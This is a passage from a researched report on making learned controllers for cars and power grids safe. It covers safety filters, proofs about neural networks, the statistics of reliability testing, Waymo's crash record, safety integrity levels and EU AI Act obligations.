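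A simpler method is to switch between a learned controller and a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves that this method guarantees safety if the dynamics are known, and tests it on the standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Switching is cruder than projection because it discards the learned controller's proposal completely instead of trying to stay near it, but engineers only need to understand the backup controller and the rule for switching to it.

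A power grid has no equivalent of standing still, because its only stationary state is a blackout. Doing nothing can let an overload continue until a relay trips. A backup plan for a grid would have to consist of actions such as cutting a wind farm's output within ten minutes, which is possible only if the wind farm is under contract and the communication link is working. Under the N-1 rule, the plan would also have to work after the loss of any one component on the list.

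### Filters on real machines

The US Air Force has used a backup controller, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually predicts where a standard recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, would take the aircraft. It takes over only when waiting longer would bring that path too close to the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

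Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is similar, but it comes with no proof and often reduces the speed of a crash rather than preventing it. In American insurance data, cars with it run into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it. Both systems supervise people, but they are still relevant to learned controllers, because a filter is designed not to rely on the source of the proposed actions, whether that is a distracted pilot or a faulty network.

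Barrier functions have a shorter record. On a modified F-16, a filter of this type supervised a human pilot in 14 scenarios over five flights and kept the aircraft within its limits in all of them. The aircraft was well instrumented and the scenarios were planned. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* reports tests in harder conditions, with a small quadrotor that flew outdoors and estimated its position from camera images. The quadrotor used exponential barrier functions and failed to maintain safety in four of the 16 field tests. This type of mathematics gives a guarantee on paper, so the failures must have come from its assumptions or its implementation.

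Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) demonstrated a backup-based filter on two quadrotors that had to avoid colliding with each other. The filter adjusted the commands so that a backup controller could always keep the quadrotors safe, though the backup never needed to take over. Each quadrotor was restricted to a vertical plane, which makes the calculation easier than in free flight.

There is less evidence from power grids. Enlit World's *Open-source AI to protect power grids from DER fluctuations* describes a projection-based learned controller from KTH, a Swedish university, in connection with the university's microgrid hardware. The article reports "guaranteed 100% safety", but the guarantee covers at most the constraints that the researchers derived from the physics of the distribution grid, and those are much easier to satisfy on a university microgrid than on a national network.

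### Proofs about the network itself

Before a network goes into use, engineers can also try to prove that it never proposes a dangerous action. Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a network computes a function made of a very large number of linear pieces, and an optimiser can search all of them for the input that causes the worst violation.

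In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) study networks that choose the output of power plants. They compute the largest constraint violation over the whole range of permitted inputs, and find that including the physical equations in training can reduce it. This calculation normally bounds the violation without guaranteeing that it is zero. If a network can overload a line by at most 3 MW, engineers could train another network against a limit 3 MW lower and check again.

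Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, verify a network that defends a grid against cyberattacks by triggering existing protection, such as load shedding, earlier than usual. Conventional protection in their model waits nine minutes before tripping generators at 60.6 Hz. Acting sooner can stop an attack, but disconnecting customers or power plants at the wrong moment also does damage. They therefore check whether the trained network's possible outputs overlap with conditions that could make the grid unsafe. They then run the trained network in real time against emulated grids with 14, 37 and 39 buses.

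A proof covers situations that tests missed, and it takes no computing time while the controller runs. But the work of proving grows quickly with the size of the network, and the proof applies only to the inputs and grid model that the engineers specified. Retraining the network also invalidates the proof, whereas a safety filter can stay the same. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues add that a network produces an answer even for a physically impossible state, where a conventional solver would report no solution. Even with a proof, engineers therefore still need a check that the inputs are within the range it covers.

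### Wrong models, false readings and bad limits

All these methods depend on a model, and an error in it can remove the protection without warning. Suppose the road is wet and the car in the barrier example can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. At 50 m from the obstacle, the filter still calculates a margin of 16.7 m and commands braking at 3.5 m/s². The car brakes as hard as it can and hits it at 10 m/s.

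A learned controller can be useful even when a good model is available to check its actions, because checking an action usually requires less information than choosing one. The car's filter needs a cautious estimate of how well the brakes work, but it doesn't need to predict where every other driver wants to go. This argument is weaker for grids, because a simulator that can check a switching action can also rank a list of them, as the best controller in the 118-bus competition did. A learned controller is then worth having only if it finds good actions that the list would miss, or finds good actions faster.

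False readings are as dangerous as a wrong model. False data that passes a grid's bad-data check would corrupt the input to both the filter and the controller, unless the filter has its own sensors. Ordinary errors matter too, because a barrier calculation done correctly still gives the wrong result if a car's camera places an obstacle 20 m too far away.

A filter also enforces whatever limit the engineers give it, even if that limit, like Spain's 435 kV, is close to the voltage at which a cascade can start. A filter that checks only whether a car's actions would cause a collision would let the car drive past a stopped school bus whenever the road was clear.

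Computing time is a more practical problem. Suppose one simulation of a national grid takes ten milliseconds. Checking a single action against the loss of each of 5,000 lines then takes 50 seconds, and checking ten alternatives takes more than eight minutes, longer than a five-minute control step. Running the simulations in parallel helps, as does using a quick calculation to rule out harmless losses first. Designers must also decide what happens if time runs out before the check is finished. A predictive filter can use its stored plan, but a shield without one must either let an unchecked action through or take no action.

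### When a filter is too cautious

Engineers can protect against model errors by assuming the worst, but caution has drawbacks too. If the car's filter always assumed a wet road, it would start to override coasting at 107 m instead of 73 m, even when the road was dry. Other drivers would move into the gap, and the filter would brake again. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. A better filter would estimate the road's grip during the drive and assume the worst only when it can't do so reliably.

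On a power grid, an overcautious filter may block the switching action that would have relieved an overload. It may also reject so many proposed actions that the backup controller runs the grid most of the time, and the grid then performs about as it did before the learned controller was installed. People tend to switch off safety systems that interrupt them too often, and then the constraint isn't enforced.

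Training a controller together with its safety filter can reduce how often the filter intervenes. In the battery dispatch experiment, the agent that trained behind the safety layer earned a higher average reward than the baseline. Operators can also record every intervention and later simulate what the blocked action would have done. In Malik's test on the large grid, the shield on its own blocked nearly 19 actions per episode, yet the lines ran slightly closer to their limits than under the unshielded flat agent.

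## How much evidence deployment requires

A safety filter makes violations rarer, but an operator still needs to know how rare before relying on the system. Running the system and counting violations works well for failures that happen every week, but if a failure should happen less than once a century, no one can collect a long enough record before deployment.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial can be a year, an hour or a mile, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

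(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three bounds its failure rate p at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials are not enough to establish that. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the exact formula, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), for any confidence level C and reliability R = 1 − p.

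| Target | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of a blackout per year | 300 years |
| At most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles |

The 1% target is the break-even point of the hypothetical grid controller discussed earlier. For the road target, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

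These are minimum figures. A single death during the test would raise the distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Automated cars whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

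Running many copies at once shortens the test only for failures that occur independently in each copy. In the earlier example, an unusual condition triggers a fault in every car of a fleet on one day in 1,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars collects 3,000 car-days in a single day, but under only one day's conditions. Ruling out such a fault with 95% confidence would take 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, however large the fleet.

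### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test much

Engineers were already debating this problem for ordinary software in the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies until the first one failed would take an average of 114 years.

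They then asked whether developers could do better by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

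t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running as long again without failure. After 100 years without a failure, the chance of one in the next year is 1/101, or about 1%. The rule of three gives 3% for the same record because it is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. An observer who starts with a strong, well-founded belief that the program is reliable can conclude more. But an observer who infers a median life of a million hours from a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed it before the test.

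Updates increase the amount of evidence required. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, so developers need a new period of failure-free operation after each fix. Retraining a neural network can change all its parameters at once, which makes it harder to argue that the earlier operating record still applies.

Software can require 10,000 years of testing when a bridge does not, because engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, and a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 60. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such continuity. It can cope with a heavy load and then fail on an unremarkable combination of inputs. Neural networks respond more smoothly than many programs do, but the attacks on simulated cars described earlier show that tiny input changes can still cause a crash.

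### Faster tests

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely, because a short test can cover many years of their decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach the target, while a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years.

Grid switching decisions are infrequent enough that a simulator can cover centuries of them quickly. At one decision every five minutes, 300 years contain about 32 million decisions. The simulator that Pan and colleagues built for their 118-bus grid completed 20 million steps in under nine minutes, so it could run the whole test in about 15 minutes. A realistic model of a national grid would be much slower, but the number of trials is clearly not the main obstacle.

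Three hundred simulated years without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the simulated grid. Before the Iberian blackout, the operators' calculations left out the relays inside solar and wind farms. A controller tested in a model with the same omission could run without failure for any number of simulated years and still cause a blackout in Spain.

Testers can reduce the distance a car must drive by staging dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs into the road once every million miles, and the car may hit at most one in 100 of these children. That limit equals one collision per 100 million miles, and demonstrating it on the road would take 300 million miles without such a collision. Staging the situation 300 times with a dummy, without hitting it, gives the same bound. However, the testers must know how often the situation occurs, their staged versions must resemble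 the real ones, and their list of situations must include every important one.

Short tests are good at exposing bad controllers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few thousand miles are plenty to reject a system like that, but accepting a good one takes hundreds of millions of miles.

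### Waymo's record

The best evidence from actual use comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
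| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Chance can't explain the gap, even with so few crashes. The upper end of the 95% interval is about nine crashes, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it used crash reports that every operator of automated cars must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

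Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Outside studies have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own judgment of which automated-car crashes were serious enough for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human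 drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The comparison with recent models largely answers an objection in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), which asked for a comparison with cars of the same age and with common driver-assistance features.

There is not yet a statistical result for deaths because, Waymo says, it has driven too few miles. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The comparison ignores fault, so a crash like this can count against Waymo.

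The results also exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. For some types of crash, the results are inconclusive. For example, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Finally, the record combines every version of the software. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before its own record showed a lower rate. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would cover that distance in about a month.

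### How a good average can hide a repeated violation

In Austin, Waymo's cars drove 21 million miles with no serious-injury crash and with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also kept illegally passing stopped school buses. These violations don't appear in the crash statistics unless they cause a crash.

Even the expected harm would be too small for a crash average to detect. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child. The 24 passes that the school district had counted by mid-January would then add 0.0024 expected serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 3.6 over the 21 million miles.

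Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 96% below the human rate for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% below it for rear-end collisions. As a result, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, even though Waymo's rate of them is lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a larger share of the total when its rate falls by less than the total rate does.

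Violations of a specific rule can be much easier to measure than rare injuries. Waymo reported thousands of school bus encounters a week. If its engineers checked 3,000 encounters and found no violation, they could say with 95% confidence that the cars break the rule at most once in 1,000 encounters. A fleet of that size could produce this evidence within weeks of a software update, if somebody checks every encounter.

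### Whether beating the average driver is enough

The main argument for accepting cars that merely beat the average driver is the harm caused by delay, discussed earlier. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk of surgery.

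However, the average driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If sobriety would have prevented all of those crashes, a car that matched the average would be about 1.7 times as deadly as a sober driver. The true ratio is lower, since some of the crashes would have happened anyway. Still, a careful driver who switched to such a car could be in more danger.

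In simulation, Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. For injuries, the choice between comparing with average drivers and comparing with sober ones hardly matters at present, because Waymo's reductions are much larger than the likely difference between the two groups. It would matter for a competitor whose cars were only 10% better than the average driver.

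The human safety benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so a system that is safer than today's human drivers may be no safer than those of 2035.

A more demanding standard would require the cars to be better on average and not much worse than a careful person in any foreseeable situation, such as meeting a school bus. The violations in Austin would breach this standard. It also requires more evidence, because splitting the driving record by situation leaves fewer events in each. Regulators could apply it now to common situations with clear rules, but for rare ones they would have to rely on staged tests.

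Comparing a new controller with human operators is barely usable as a test for power grids. A country may go decades without a national blackout, so nobody knows the operators' failure rate precisely enough. A country also cannot run half of its customers on one grid and half on another to see which fails first. A grid controller therefore needs an absolute target, such as a maximum yearly chance of causing a blackout.

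### Integrity levels

Engineers who can't measure a failure rate can still set a target for it and control how people build the system. The main international standard for this is IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems in industry. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with the following failure-rate limits for functions that operate continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean test needed for 95% confidence |
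|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The required level depends on how much harm a failure could do, how likely that harm is, and what other protection exists. For hardware that wears out, engineers calculate the failure rate from records of how often each part breaks. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for designing, reviewing and testing it, with stricter requirements at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while conceding that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Software's level is therefore based more on how carefully it was developed than on a measured failure rate.

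Careful development is weaker evidence than it seems. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh system still has about an 8% chance of missing its target.

Learned controllers fit this approach badly because the prescribed methods assume that engineers can trace each part of a program to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the individual weights in a neural network. A practical workaround is to assign the integrity level to the safety filter instead of the controller.

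Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours, a separate filter blocks such actions, and the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To meet the target, the filter can miss at most one in 10,000 dangerous proposals. Showing this takes 30,000 dangerous proposals with no misses, which testers can generate in a simulator. Testing the whole system in operation would take 30 million hours. This reduction in testing is probably the best practical argument for enforcing hard constraints separately from the controller.

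The calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to fail when the controller fails. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A filter and a controller that use the same wrong estimate of the grid's state could easily fail together.

### Safety cases and staged release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a grid controller, the main claim might be that it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout. More specific claims would support it, for example that the filter simulates every switching action, that the simulated flows matched the measured ones to within 2% last year, and that operators regain control within a minute if communications fail. A reviewer can then check which claims lack support.

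The quality of a safety case depends on who writes and reviews it. The writer is usually the developer, who has reason to find it convincing. Littlewood and Strigini criticize how often people combine different kinds of evidence informally, and they show that even a rigorous combination adds only modest confidence. Waymo says it assesses every software release against its safety criteria, so the release that made its cars pass school buses presumably met those criteria.

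Staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. The controller at first only gives advice, then acts with a person's approval, and finally acts alone. A year of advice at five-minute intervals covers about 105,000 decisions. If none of them is dangerous, the rate of dangerous decisions is at most about one in 35,000. The limit for the invented grid controller was one fatal decision in ten million. A year of advice couldn't show that a controller meets that limit, though it would expose a poor one.

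Testing a controller only as an adviser also misses errors that arise when it must respond to the results of its own actions. Human approval helps less over time, since people who have accepted hundreds of good proposals tend to stop checking them. An operator can compensate by limiting what the controller can do, for instance by starting it in one district where the worst error would cut off a few thousand customers.

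Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how fast to expand deployment. For a 90% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, that stage should be at most one ninth as long as the failure-free operation so far. For example, nine years without a failure would justify a next stage of one year. A company with good independent evidence of safety could expand faster, but few companies would accept a pace close to this slow.

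Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews. These reviews need incident reports. NHTSA's reporting order made the studies of Waymo possible, but it covers crashes, so a rule violation that doesn't cause one can go unreported. Mandatory reports of serious violations and filter interventions would give regulators more data sooner.

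### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers grids most directly. It classifies AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that this is because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

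The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance has no safety purpose, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it can still qualify because of the consequences of its failure. A learned controller that switches power lines to save money would be high-risk if its errors could endanger people by blacking out a city.

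A supplier might argue that a conventional safety filter blocks every dangerous action, so the learned part can't endanger anyone. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

A supplier that puts a system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For learned controllers, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

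The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. They set no maximum failure rate and don't mention hard constraints. They mostly don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle safety laws, where corresponding requirements are to be added later. The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly, and AI requirements specific to machinery are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

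Technical standards go into more detail but are mostly voluntary. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI, with guidance on safety requirements, training data and monitoring in use. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report for industry in general, describes methods for using AI inside safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, but it doesn't require any of them.

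Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries issued joint principles in December 2025 for using AI in industrial control systems. The principles are also voluntary, and they stress human oversight and the ability to fall back safely when the AI fails.

The European System Operation Guideline, which is binding, already requires grid operators to comply with the N-1 rule whether a person, an optimiser or a neural network chose the switching action.
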